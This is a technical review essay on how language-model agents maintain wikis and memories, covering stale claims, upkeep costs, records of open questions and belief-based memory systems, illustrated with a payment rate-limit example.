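In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *LLM Wiki*, a short design for a knowledge base that a language model writes and maintains. The design has three layers. The raw sources are articles, notes and data that the model reads but never changes. The wiki is a folder of linked text pages that the model writes about people, things, concepts and comparisons. The schema is a file of instructions on how to organise the pages and what to do when a new source arrives.

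For each new source, the model writes a summary, revises the pages the source affects, which may be 10 to 15, and adds a line to a dated log. When the user asks a question, the model reads an index, opens the relevant pages and answers from them, and the user can save a good answer as a new page. Periodically, the user asks for a health check, which Karpathy calls "lint" after the tools that check code for mistakes. The model looks for contradictions, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that nothing links to, concepts that lack a page, and gaps that a web search could fill. It can also propose new questions.

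In this design, the provider's email would become a raw source, and the limit would appear on a page about the provider and perhaps on another about the workers. A notice in June should lead the model to revise both pages. The email would be kept, so anyone could still check in July where the figure of 100 came from. Karpathy's check can find the unanswered question, but the design has no set place to keep it, so it may be lost when the session ends if nobody follows it up.

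People who built on the design have added markers much like those on Wikipedia. Nous Research's instructions for its Hermes agent include optional labels for pages that rest on weak evidence or contain an unresolved contradiction. The periodic check lists these pages for review so that weak claims do not gradually come to look accepted. Links to missing pages can also mark gaps, as red links do on Wikipedia. A user who maintains about 7,500 notes on computer infrastructure wrote in the comments on Karpathy's page that such links count as knowledge not yet written in that collection.

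### Replacing a stale claim or keeping it in place

When a page changes in Karpathy's design, the old wording may survive only in the files' version history, which a model has no particular reason to read when answering a question. In *Beyond Memory*, Moreira and Sweet (2026) argue that the old wording should stay visible. In their template, contributors may add to pages and amend them but never delete them. They write a correction on a new page and add a note to the old page pointing to the new one. Moreira and Sweet argue that today's reader benefits from a clean current version, and that a visible history helps the next person avoid the same mistake.

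Their best evidence comes from a program that reads company websites and answers a fixed list of 20 questions about each. Two experiments had reported answers to all 20. A researcher noticed an answer the model had drawn from "prior knowledge" instead of the website, went back through the saved results, and found that the program had been counting replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. Without those replies, the scores fell to 14 and 12. After a repair and a fresh run, both experiments scored 18. The wiki still contains all three sets of figures.

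The software had recorded admissions of ignorance as knowledge, so this error was as much about open questions as about stale claims. It is weaker evidence for keeping old claims in place, because the researcher recalculated the scores from saved individual answers. A wiki that replaced its headline figures but kept those answers would have allowed the same audit. Moreira and Sweet did not compare their template with any other system.

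They contrast it with *LLM Wiki v2*, a successor to Karpathy's design that they say overwrites stale claims. But in the document itself, its pseudonymous developer, rohitg00 (2026), wants each new claim to link to the one it supersedes, with the old version "preserved but marked stale". The two designs differ more in how prominent the old claim remains than in whether they keep it.

LLM Wiki v2 departs further from the original by letting entries fade. Each claim has a confidence score that falls with time and rises with support from new sources, and entries that nobody has opened or confirmed for months rank lower in search results. Opening an entry restarts that period. This may keep a busy wiki tidy, but opening a note doesn't show that it is still true. An agent that checked the March limit every day would keep it from fading long after June. A rarely opened note on how the provider counts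 could fade even though the speed of both workers depends on it.

*EvoWiki* (Chen, Wang and Que, 2026) describes software that turns the records of successive meetings into a wiki and keeps old claims after new ones replace them. Each entry lists a thing, one of its attributes, the attribute's value, when that value took effect, a status, and the supporting passage from the meeting. When a later meeting changes a decision, the software ends the old entry's period of validity, labels it "Overturned" and links it to its replacement. An attribute can have at most one active value. The model reads that value to answer questions about the present, and the value valid at the time to answer questions about an earlier date. The software also tracks each discussion from proposal to decision to avoid recording suggestions as decisions.

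Chen and colleagues tested EvoWiki on six sets of questions, including two they built around simulated projects whose decisions keep changing. With each of two models, EvoWiki's average accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative. The systems also differ in how they extract facts and how much the model reads before it answers, so the labels alone may not explain the gain. Allowing only one active value gives a clear answer once something is decided, but an agent that still considers both "per key" and "per account" possible would have to record them in some other way.

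### What upkeep costs

In support of the design, Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the bookkeeping grows faster than the benefit, whereas a language model doesn't get bored and can edit 15 files at once. Karpathy concludes that the cost of maintenance is "near zero". A commenter on the page objected in June 2026 that if a model keeps rewriting the same pages, fine distinctions may disappear and invented details may come to be accepted as facts. The commenter also objected that a complete check for contradictions takes much more computation as the wiki grows. Comparing every page with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 pages and 499,500 for 1,000.

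Another user replied with an arrangement that requires less checking. When a source arrives, the model compares it only with the 8 to 15 pages it affects. If there is a serious contradiction, the process stops until the user resolves it, and a script that needs no model prevents anyone from saving the wiki in the meantime. The periodic check covers pages that have changed and pages within a link or two of them. This can miss a conflict between two old, unconnected pages, so the user still runs a full check after adding many sources. In the payment example, the June change would bring the page about the workers up for review only if that page were linked to the page about the limit.

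These routines depend on detecting when a source changes. Taktile, a software company, built a wiki from shared documents and web pages whose editors did not know that anything depended on them. The company found this wiki much harder to maintain than one built from files it controlled. A weekly job looks for contradictions and outdated claims, and the system also rechecks the wiki's facts when someone asks a question. LangChain faced a similar problem with OpenWiki, which documents program code that keeps changing. OpenWiki stores the evidence for each factual claim so it can identify which passages to revisit when that evidence changes.

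A knowledge base can also divide repairs by difficulty. *LLM-Wiki*, the system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026), fixes broken links and missing sections with ordinary code, which takes very little compute. It uses a language model, which takes more, to fix unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. It also records recurring mistakes in an "Error Book" and turns them into instructions for writing later pages.

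*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) measured some of the costs of a model-compiled wiki, using hypotheses and scoring rules registered in advance. The same model answered 13 questions about 24 research papers, either by browsing a wiki it had compiled or from passages found by a single search of the originals. Building the wiki took about 905 million tokens, while preparing the search took 1.4 million. Most of the wiki's tokens came from rereading stored text, which providers bill at a steep discount, but the wiki still cost about 100 times as much after adjusting for that. Each question also used about 21 times as many tokens with the wiki, although Cochran had expected questions to be cheaper that way and eventually make up for the cost of building it.

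The wiki cost more, but its answers scored 6.6 points higher on a ten-point scale for connecting findings from different papers. This result rests on four questions, and the wiki's answers were about twice as long. A search that first split each question into parts closed roughly 94% of the gap in synthesis scores at a lower cost. Because the 24 papers never changed, the experiment tested building and using the wiki but not maintaining it.

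*Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) tested upkeep on a stream of news but had trouble with the scoring. On questions about recent events, a language model judge gave 3.97 out of 5 to answers written without a wiki, 3.83 to answers from a wiki that nobody had updated, and 3.71 to answers from a wiki that the system kept current. The events happened after the answering model was trained, so the answers without a wiki were probably wrong, but they sounded confident. The paper treats the ranking as a failure of the judge, which leaves the value of the updates unmeasured.

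That difficulty also affects a proposed remedy for drift. In *Memory as Metabolism*, Miteski (2026) argues that a personal wiki comes to protect its owner's settled views because each new claim has to fit with what is already there, so a single contradictory note looks like an error and is set aside. Miteski would hold new notes in a buffer and consider them together, so that three that support one another could challenge an established page. The system would exempt a page from routine deletion if many others depend on it, but would occasionally suspend that page, repeat questions that had relied on it, and check whether the answers got worse. Miteski has not implemented the design. The suspension test would need a reliable way to grade the answers, since a judge that prefers a confident old answer to a correct new one would favor keeping the stale page.

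## How do current agents write down what they have not settled?

Several systems published in 2026 keep a separate record of what an agent has left unfinished while it searches the web or runs experiments for hours. Some list facts the agent has yet to find, while others list hypotheses under test, failed attempts, or actions to take later. The systems also differ in who writes an entry, who reads it and what closes it.

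It is harder to say whether such a record improves an agent's work. Most of these systems also change how the agent plans, searches or checks its results, so a better score for the whole system doesn't show that the record helped. A fair test would compare two agents that differ only in whether they keep the record. None of the papers behind these systems makes that comparison for open questions. Two come close for lists of future actions, where the gains were small or uneven.

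### Who sees the open issues

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Proactive Memory Agent, a second model that watches an agent at work and keeps notes in three parts. Knowledge notes hold facts such as task requirements and file paths, procedural notes hold attempts and their outcomes, and a status field holds progress, open issues and unresolved risks. After each step, the memory agent reads the last eight messages, updates its notes, and may send the acting agent a short reminder. The acting agent never sees the status field, so an open issue can prompt a reminder without taking up space in the acting agent's context window. The paper gives no rule for closing an issue, which presumably disappears when the memory agent rewrites the field without it.

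With Claude Opus 4.6 keeping the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45.9% of the 85 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 37.6% on its own. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting agent, the score rose from 43.5% to 45.9%, or two more tasks. On τ²-Bench, which has 278 simulated customer-service conversations, Sonnet improved from 55.0% to 61.8% and Opus from 66.2% to 68.7%.

No variant in the paper removes only the status field. The closest one discards all the notes, so the second model gives advice based only on recent messages. This lowered Sonnet's average over three kinds of customer service from 64.3% to 61.0%. But that average gives airline conversations, where the notes helped most, the same weight as each of the two larger groups. The percentages work out to 170 successful conversations with the notes and 169 without them. Most of the gain on this benchmark could therefore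 come from a second model's advice, whether or not it keeps notes.

*SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the gaps in a search among many agents. It treats a search request as a set of tables to fill in. A request to compare payment providers, for example, might produce a table with a row for each provider and a column for how it counts requests. A coverage map marks each cell as missing, filled, uncertain or unreachable, and flags cells where sources disagree. A coordinating agent sees all the gaps and assigns them, while each search agent sees only the cells it has to fill.

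Software around the search agents updates the map, so an agent cannot forget to record what it found. The software extracts values from each page an agent opens, and fills a cell only if it can match the value to that cell and to a passage on the page. It also keeps a shared failure memory, which lists the type of failure, the action that failed, advice on what to do instead, how often the failure has happened and when it last happened.

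On WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 requests for large tables, SearchOS reached an F1 score of 80.3 for individual cells, and the best of five other systems reached 76.0. On questions from the GISA benchmark that ask for a set of items, SearchOS scored 76.5 against 63.1. Zhang and colleagues took the best of three runs for each question. Removing the system's library of search techniques lowered its WideSearch score by 2.0 points. They also tested other ways of planning tables and scheduling agents, but they did not remove the coverage map or the failure memory, so the contribution of either is unknown.

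The map also leaves out undiscovered rows in any table that already has some. It counts a table with no rows as unfinished, but otherwise measures progress as the share of known cells that are filled. A table of five payment providers could therefore count as complete even if a sixth exists.

### What closes an entry

*AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026) is a system that looks for research topics and develops methods. Its agents share a graph of papers, methods, benchmarks and research gaps that lasts from one project to the next. Each gap has a description, a type, a severity and a mark that shows whether it is verified. Several agents first look for gaps separately, then read one another's findings and report again. The word "verified" can be misleading, because it means that at least two agents reported the gap in the second round.

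Verification therefore means only that the gap appears to be real. If two agents agreed that nobody knew how the payment provider counts requests, the gap would be verified, but the question would still be open. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the second agent may be repeating what it read from the first. The graph can separately record that a method solves a gap, but this doesn't change whether the gap is marked as verified.

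Long tested AI-Supervisor on 27 tasks, each based on a published paper that had addressed a real gap. A language model rated how well the best gap found for each task matched the paper. AI-Supervisor averaged 4.44 out of 5, against 4.15 for the same model brainstorming without the graph. In a second test, the system worked through three related projects in turn. Long reports that earlier knowledge informed the search for gaps in all three projects when the graph carried over, and in two when the model had only text summaries of previous projects. The difference may not mean much, because the first project had no predecessor and one would therefore expect at most two. None of the experiments removed only the gap entries from the graph.

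*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out research and writes it up. The system links each research problem to a gap in earlier work, then to a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. The gap serves as a fixed reference point to keep the later steps on topic. Its entry has a description and references to the literature, but no mark for verified or unverified and no status that could change from open to closed. In one run, the gap was about needlessly complicated text classifiers, but the hypothesis was about patterns of attention inside a model. The experiment ran without errors, but an inspection found the mismatch, and the system rewrote the hypothesis and everything that followed from it.

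EviGraph scored 86.45% on 25 machine-learning topics, against 60.37% for the better of two other research systems using the same language model. Across this benchmark and another, 37.85% of the claims in its papers could be traced to evidence from the research, compared with 27% for the better alternative. Ren and colleagues give no results for separate components because they think removing one would change the conditions for all the others. That is a real difficulty, but they could have kept the graph and switched off only the comparison between gaps and hypotheses.

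The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*) has the strictest rules for closing an entry. The agent records each possible explanation as a hypothesis under a research question, with a testable prediction and an estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid.

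The software accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only if it has 0.2 or less. In one example, a hypothesis started at 0.35, fell to 0.16 after a test and was refuted. An agent that cannot test a hypothesis any further can mark it "dormant", with a reason. Every change goes into a log that the agent can add to but not edit, so a person can later see why an entry was closed.

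The experiments asked which crystal structures a particular simulation model prefers, and why. In one run on each of three families of compounds, an agent using GPT-5.5 proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses and settled or shelved all of them. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared it on one family with an agent that made plans but did not use the protocol, running each three times. Of the planning agent's steps that they classified, 83% were tests and none were belief updates. But only the first agent had a tool for updating beliefs, and each use of it automatically counted as an update, so the difference partly reflects how updates were measured. The comparison did not assess whether the agents' answers were correct.

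Weaker models had trouble completing the records. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses open. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of them. These failures are a practical reason to have software record the evidence, as SearchOS does, instead of relying on the agent.

### What the agent has already tried

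An agent can return to a question more easily if it knows which approaches have failed. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) uses a separate agent, called a curator, to record failed attempts from the code and logs they leave behind. The curator writes down the approach, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. It also classifies the failure using fixed lists, for example as local, general or limited to certain conditions. Before its next experiment, a research agent has to adopt or reject each record and explain its choice.

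Wang first tested the records on 38 scientific programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 at the first attempt, 12 on a fresh attempt without any record, and 14 with one record of the earlier failure. It passed 17 with ordinary debugging, in which it saw its previous code and error output over three rounds. With a record that summarised three failed rounds, it passed 18, but this method included a fourth attempt that ordinary debugging did not have, so the one-task lead is weak evidence for the format.

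One of these tasks does show how a record can help. The model had to predict one person's brain signals from another's, and it tried three versions of a neural network, all of which ran out of time. The curator identified them as the same failed approach and recommended a simple linear regression, which passed.

A second experiment tested records of failures separately from records of successes. The agents studied three problems about interacting waves. They solved none without records, one with only success records, and all three with either failure records alone or both kinds. Wang suggests that failure records are useful because a method that works on one problem often fails on a related one, and the records show where it failed. But the failure records also included workable settings, and this advice may have helped the agents as much as the warnings did. Three problems are too few to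 separate the two effects. The agents also logged their research questions in every condition, so the experiment does not test whether writing down the questions helped.

### Intentions that wait for a cue

Suppose that in March the booking agent decides to write to the payment provider on Monday. This is a pending intention, because the agent knows what to do and is waiting for the right moment. Psychologists call the ability to carry out such intentions prospective memory. An open question, such as how the provider counts requests, has no such moment, because useful evidence could arrive at any time and from any source.

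Sending the email completes the intention, but the question stays open until a reply or other evidence answers it. An agent that stored only "ask the provider" would have no record of the open question after sending the email. If the provider published the answer on Sunday, the question would close and the agent could cancel the email.

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Pro-Memory, a memory for pending intentions. Each entry records a goal, an optional condition for acting, whether the goal is one-off or recurring, and links to the observations that prompted it. When something relevant happens, a language model decides whether to act, look for a missing fact or wait. A one-off intention closes when the agent takes the action, when evidence shows that the goal is already fulfilled, or when the user withdraws it. The paper distinguishes taking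 an action from achieving its goal, but Pro-Memory keeps no entry for the goal after the action.

Tests of prospective memory provide the closest evidence on whether a list of open matters helps. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulates a week in 80 steps. During that week, an agent has to complete 81 tasks at the right time, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens, while carrying on with its other daily activities. Some cues appear only if the agent checks the clock, its email or another source, and the list of available actions includes decoys.

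In one condition, the only addition was a to-do list where the agent recorded its intentions, when to act on them and whether it had done so. Averaged over eight models, the F1 score rose from 60.0 to 62.8, and the total number of wrong or badly timed actions fell from 199 to 134. The list helped six models, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 78.9 to 74.8 and Mistral Large's from 75.3 to 66.7. Success on tasks announced on an earlier day also fell, from 25 of 56 (44.6%) to 21 of 56 (37.5%), with seven such tasks per model. The difference is small, but a list of intentions should be most useful for these tasks.

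The agent did better when it could turn on periodic reminders to check for cues than when it used the list. With these optional reminders, it scored 65.1 on average and succeeded on half of the tasks from earlier days. Forced reminders every 30 simulated minutes lowered the score to 57.8 and led to 489 wrong or badly timed actions. The agent evidently needs a way to return to its intentions, but more frequent prompts can make it act too readily.

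Pro-Memory scored 76.0 on the same benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 72.7 for the Proactive Memory Agent and 52.2 without added memory. In this test, Pro-Memory also learned from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day. With GPT-4o it did not use that feedback, and its lead over the Proactive Memory Agent shrank to one point (70.1 to 69.1).

Bei and colleagues also tested a version that discarded its pending intentions whenever a new event arrived. The score fell by 2.2 points with Sonnet and 1.9 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The acting model could still read earlier events in its context window, so the intentions might matter more over weeks or months. For Haiku, the links to evidence made a larger difference. When the system read the most recent observations instead of the ones linked to an intention, the score fell by 8.5 points and the false alarm rate more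 than doubled.

### The payment question as a record

The formats differ most in how an entry closes, and two of them have no rule for it at all:

| Record | What an entry holds | Who writes it | Who reads it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive Memory Agent's status field | Progress, open issues and risks | Memory agent | Memory agent only | A rewrite that leaves it out |
| SearchOS's coverage map | The state of one table cell, with evidence | Software around the agents | Coordinator, and the agent assigned to the cell | A value matched to a passage |
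| AI-Supervisor's gap | Description, type, severity, verified or not | Research agents | All agents | No rule, though a link can name a solution |
| EviGraph's gap | A limitation of earlier work, with references | Graph-building model | Inspecting and repairing models | No rule |
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Hypothesis, prediction, probability and history | Research agent | The same agent and human researchers | A probability past the threshold, or shelving |
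| Negative Knowledge | Failed route, reason and alternative | Curator | Later research agents | Nothing automatic; people can revise it |
| Pro-Memory's intention | Goal, condition, frequency and evidence | Controlling model | Controlling model | Action, fulfilment or withdrawal |
| PM-Bench's to-do list | Intention, cue or time, and completion | Acting agent | Acting agent | The agent marks it as done |

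None of these formats has all the fields needed to record the payment question, but together they have most of them. The record below shows the question at the end of March, after the agent has withdrawn the forum post's answer.

| Field | Entry | Published system with a similar field |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | How does the provider count requests against its limit? | Hypothesis Evolution Protocol; Negative Knowledge's research log |
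| Possible answers | Per key, per account, something else | Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, as separate hypotheses |
| Answers ruled out | Per address, according to the support page | Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, as a refuted hypothesis |
| Why it matters | If the provider counts per account, two workers at 50 a minute are safe only while the limit is at least 100 | AI-Supervisor has a severity label, but no link to a decision |
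| What was tried | Read the support page, which gave a partial answer; read a forum post, which concerned another product | Negative Knowledge; SearchOS's failure memory |
| What would answer it | A written reply from the provider, or a test with two keys on one account | Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, as a testable prediction |
| When to look again | On 7 April if there is no reply; at once if the limit changes, the provider refuses a request, or someone adds a worker | Pro-Memory, as a condition for acting |
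| Status | Open; email sent on 31 March | SearchOS; Hypothesis Evolution Protocol |
| Evidence needed to close it | A link to the reply or the test result | SearchOS; Hypothesis Evolution Protocol |

In a simple test, the agent could send 60 requests in one minute through each of two keys on the same account, preferably where this would not disrupt real payments. If the provider counts requests per key, both keys stay within the limit of 100. If it counts them per account, the total is 120 and the provider should refuse some requests.

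The email itself belongs in a separate intention, which closes when the agent sends the email. The date in the "when to look again" field then brings the question back if no reply comes. The other conditions connect the question to events that would make it urgent. In June, a notice of the new limit would bring up the record. If the notice never arrived, the first refused request would bring it up, and the agent would already have two likely explanations to check.

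None of these systems connects a question to a decision that depends on its answer, so the explicit link to the workers' speed is an addition. Nobody has tested the combined record, and each extra field takes effort to write and keep up to date.

### What the records cost

Lists of open matters tend to grow. AI-Supervisor never deletes an entry from its graph, which grew from 487 to 743 entries when a second research field was added. It also never changes a verified gap back to unverified, so the gap would stay marked as verified even if a later paper showed that it had never existed. SearchOS limits growth in its failure memory by increasing a counter when a failure recurs. Pro-Memory has a storage limit and considers at most eight intentions at a step, which limits computation but could leave a ninth unconsidered when it is due.

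Reading and writing the entries also takes computation. Wang's wave experiments used a collection of 58 records, 43 of them about failures. If each were as long as those in the programming tests, about 300 tokens, the whole collection would add about 17,000 tokens to every proposal. Writing one record took about another 19,000 tokens. With that included, a single record and a second attempt used 53,000 tokens, close to the 56,000 used by three rounds of ordinary debugging, while the summary of three failures used 101,000. This computation is easier to justify when many later attempts can use the same record.

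A system can also close a question too easily. In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent that proposes a hypothesis also estimates its probability and certifies the evidence. The thresholds prevent a verdict at 0.6, but the agent can still raise its estimate to 0.8 on weak grounds. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 in the three main runs ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged those hypotheses well or may not have tested them severely enough. They propose automatic checks or an independent auditor. A simpler safeguard for the payment record would be to require a source outside the agent, such as the provider's reply, before the question closes.

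Finally, open issues can distract an agent from its work. Wu and colleagues tested a system that sends the acting agent selected reminders and can skip a step when choosing whether to send one. It succeeded in 170 of 278 customer-service conversations. A version that showed the agent all the notes at every step succeeded in 163, and one that had to send a reminder at every step succeeded in 171. This suggests that choosing what to show mattered more than being able to send nothing, though differences this small could be chance. Some reminders also presented guesses too confidently or raised needless concerns that led to extra checks.

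The quality of the model that chooses the reminders also matters. When Wu and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, choose them, the acting agent's average score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After the same model was trained for this role, the score rose to 0.734. Explicitly linking a question to the decisions it affects could make the choice easier. For example, the booking agent needs to consider how the provider counts requests before it changes a worker's speed, but not when it corrects a customer's address.

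## How can a memory keep several possible answers to one question?

The record of the payment question lists possible answers but not how likely each one is. Several systems from 2026 also store these likelihoods. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with an agent whose repeated calls to an online service all time out. A memory that keeps one conclusion stores "API X failed", although the service may only have been limiting requests for a few minutes. The agent then avoids the service, so it never makes the call that would show the note to be wrong. Changing the note to "API X works" helps only until the next timeout.

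The agent makes this mistake because it sees only part of the world. The provider's counting rule is a hidden state, and emails and error messages are observations that give clues to it. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states *s*, given the agent's observations *o* and actions *a* so far:

*b*ₜ(*s*) = Pr(*s*ₜ = *s* | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

Olsson and Westlund represent a question as a set of answers, while a belief state gives each answer a probability. An exact belief state would contain everything from the past that matters for the next action, but no agent can calculate one for an open-ended world.

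### How BeliefMem updates its candidates

Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, approximates a belief state one attribute at a time. For example, the provider's counting method is an attribute, and each possible value is a candidate with its own record.

1. After a session, a language model extracts candidates, cites the dialogue that supports them, and rates the strength of the evidence from 0 to 1.
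2. If a candidate is new, the system stores it with a value between 0.7 and 0.9. A rating of 0.6 therefore becomes 0.7.
3. If the store already holds the candidate, the system raises its value by a rule called Noisy-OR. It also cuts any rival candidate for the same attribute to 0.25 and keeps the earlier values as history.
4. At retrieval, the system ranks attributes by relevance and by how recently they changed. The acting model sees up to four candidates for each attribute, with their values.

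An attribute ranks lower as it ages, but the probabilities of its values don't change, so a limit of 100 recorded in March would look just as probable in July.

Noisy-OR combines a candidate's current value *p* with new evidence of strength Δ:

*p*′ = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ)

The rule treats each piece of evidence as an independent chance to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion lacks support only if every piece fails. BeliefMem caps the result at 0.99.

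Suppose a colleague emails that the provider counts per account, and the model rates this evidence at 0.6. A log then shows that the provider refused a request in a minute when the two workers together exceeded the limit, though neither did alone. The model rates the log at 0.5, because a temporary fault could also explain the refusal. The values in the table are calculated with the rule, but without BeliefMem's minimum starting value.

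| Evidence for "per account" | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Email and log | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.80 |
| The same email, counted twice | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.84 |
| The same email twice, and the log | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.92 |

The memory could easily count the email twice if someone quotes it in a later thread. The second copy contains no new evidence, but it would raise the value more than finding the log does, and six copies would raise it to the cap.

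*When Not to Write Memory* (2026) warns that "repetition is not evidence" and treats repeated observations as correlated evidence instead of separate votes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact copies, but that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message even when nothing confirms the source. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several remedies for double counting against exact probabilities, including removing duplicates and discounting overlapping reports. An agent can apply such remedies reliably only if its store records which reports share a source.

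BeliefMem handles contrary evidence more crudely. Suppose "per account" stands at 0.8 when the agent reads a forum post in favour of "per key", which the model rates at only 0.3. BeliefMem raises that rating to its minimum of 0.7 and cuts "per account" to 0.25, so one weak post outweighs the email and the log. Under the published rules, an observation that supports a single candidate always moves it ahead of all the others. The ranking then follows the latest observation, much as it would in a store that overwrites old values, but the agent can still see the older answer.

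### Whether the values must sum to one

If the answers exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities must sum to 1. Liao and colleagues accept this as the ideal but deliberately don't enforce it. New answers can appear at any time, and a well-supported answer should not lose value merely because the list has grown. After the forum post, the two stored values sum to 0.95. An attribute with one candidate at 0.99 and three at 0.25 each would total 1.74. An agent can use such values to rank the answers, but can't use them directly to calculate a risk.

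*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests a stricter design, in which the probabilities of an attribute's possible values always sum to 1. "Unknown" can be one of those values. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each answer by how likely the observation would be if that answer were true, then rescales the results. If "per key" and "per account" start at 0.5 each, an email saying "per account" from a source that is right 60% of the time raises that answer to 0.6. A source that is right half the time changes nothing. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent double counting by itself. If the agent treated a second copy of the email as independent evidence, it would raise "per account" to 0.69.

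On 385 LoCoMo questions, Singh found that this careful updating made little difference. When a language model judged the answers, keeping only the newest value scored 72.5 and the full system scored 69.6. The two scored almost the same on word overlap with the correct answers. Singh attributes this to ordinary conversations rarely containing conflicting statements from sources of different reliability.

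Bayesian updating did better on invented scenarios that contained such conflicts. Singh's system estimated reliability from wording, giving "I think" less weight than "confirmed", and found the current value every time. Keeping the newest value succeeded 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the statements succeeded 90% of the time. But in scenarios where the true statement was worded hesitantly and the false one confidently, the system scored 0, while keeping the newest value scored 42.

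### What BeliefMem's results show

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. They compared it with six other memory systems on each. The table gives the main results, including those for two reduced versions of BeliefMem. The LoCoMo score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the ALFWorld score is the percentage of tasks completed.

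| System | LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, with Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 59.9 |
| Best other system in the same tests | 35.2 (Mem0) | 54.0 (ReadAgent) |
| BeliefMem with candidates but no values | 28.5 | 51.8 |
| BeliefMem with only the likeliest candidate | 22.6 | 28.7 |

On ALFWorld, keeping the alternatives accounts for most of the difference between the last row and the first. On LoCoMo, showing their values matters more than keeping them. The version with only one candidate may be an unfairly weak comparison, because it scored well below Mem0 on both tests even though Mem0 also stores single conclusions.

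BeliefMem's lead over other systems is also less certain than it looks. Mem0's developers had reported 41.0 on LoCoMo with the same model, which would reduce BeliefMem's lead there to 1.4 points. On ALFWorld, BeliefMem scored 59.9 using 1,500 of the 3,000 available records of expert play. With 2,000 records it scored 53.3, slightly below ReadAgent.

Neither test reproduces the problem with API X. The researchers built the ALFWorld memory before the test began, so an agent's own mistaken actions could not add misleading evidence to it. In a separate experiment that comes closer, Liao and colleagues selected 102 strongly flawed memories and supplied a mixture of correct and misleading observations over ten updates. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored one conclusion per entry, and took 4.75 updates on average to correct one. But the agent received these observations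 whatever it did, whereas with API X it would first have to decide to try the service again.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between two versions of an agent in ALFWorld and the science simulation ScienceWorld. One tracked only what it had seen, while the other also kept a belief about where unseen objects might be and consistently did better. This belief lasted for only one task, so the result supports keeping alternatives but doesn't show that they remain useful over months.

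### Confidence in words

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbers with seven verbal labels. One model maintains a list of short claims, each with a label. A second model chooses actions from the goal, that list and the latest observation, without reading the full history. The table paraphrases the rule for each label and adds an example from the payment case.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
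|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Observed directly this turn | The provider has just refused a request |
| Almost certain | Observed earlier, with no contrary evidence since | The limit is 100 |
| Probable | Inferred from the goal or a strong pattern | Requests will rise on Friday evening |
| Possible | Not checked, but the context gives some reason to think so | The provider counts per account |
| Unlikely | Related places checked without finding support | The provider publishes its counting rule |
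| Doubtful | Contrary evidence exists | The provider counts per address |
| Unknown | No evidence | Another program uses the same account |

The labels record why the agent is confident as well as how confident it is. But a belief counts as almost certain as long as there is no evidence against it, so if no notice arrived in June, "the limit is 100" would still count as almost certain in July.

The researchers trained both models by trial and error on one type of text adventure and tested them on three. With a 4-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE won 79.3% of games, compared with 74.0% for a model trained to choose actions directly from the history. When the researchers allowed only two degrees of confidence, "confirmed" and "unknown", the score fell to 65.3%. With a smaller model, it fell less, from 72.8% to 68.3%. Intermediate degrees of confidence therefore helped in these games.

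### Storing shared evidence once

A text list of possible answers can repeat the same information under each one. If "per key" and "per account" are both possible, each may come with the same support page, unanswered email and test plan. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that this repetition uses up limited space. A system must then drop some of its findings or some of its hypotheses.

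LAMB stores its belief as vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of text. A "Common" vector holds what the hypotheses share, and eight "Delta" vectors hold what differs between them. Each hypothesis has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. After every action, the system compares each hypothesis's prediction with what happened, updates the vectors and recalculates the weights. The model that chooses actions receives the hypotheses separately, because averaging them could blend incompatible answers.

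Each hypothesis can also describe several facts together. Suppose a mug is in either a cabinet or a sink. If a memory gives each location a probability of 0.5 and treats the two as independent, it implies a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. The memory can rule out these impossible cases by storing two hypotheses with a weight of 0.5 each, one with the mug only in the cabinet and the other with it only in the sink. Similarly, one hypothesis could record both the provider's counting method and whether the workers' current speed is safe.

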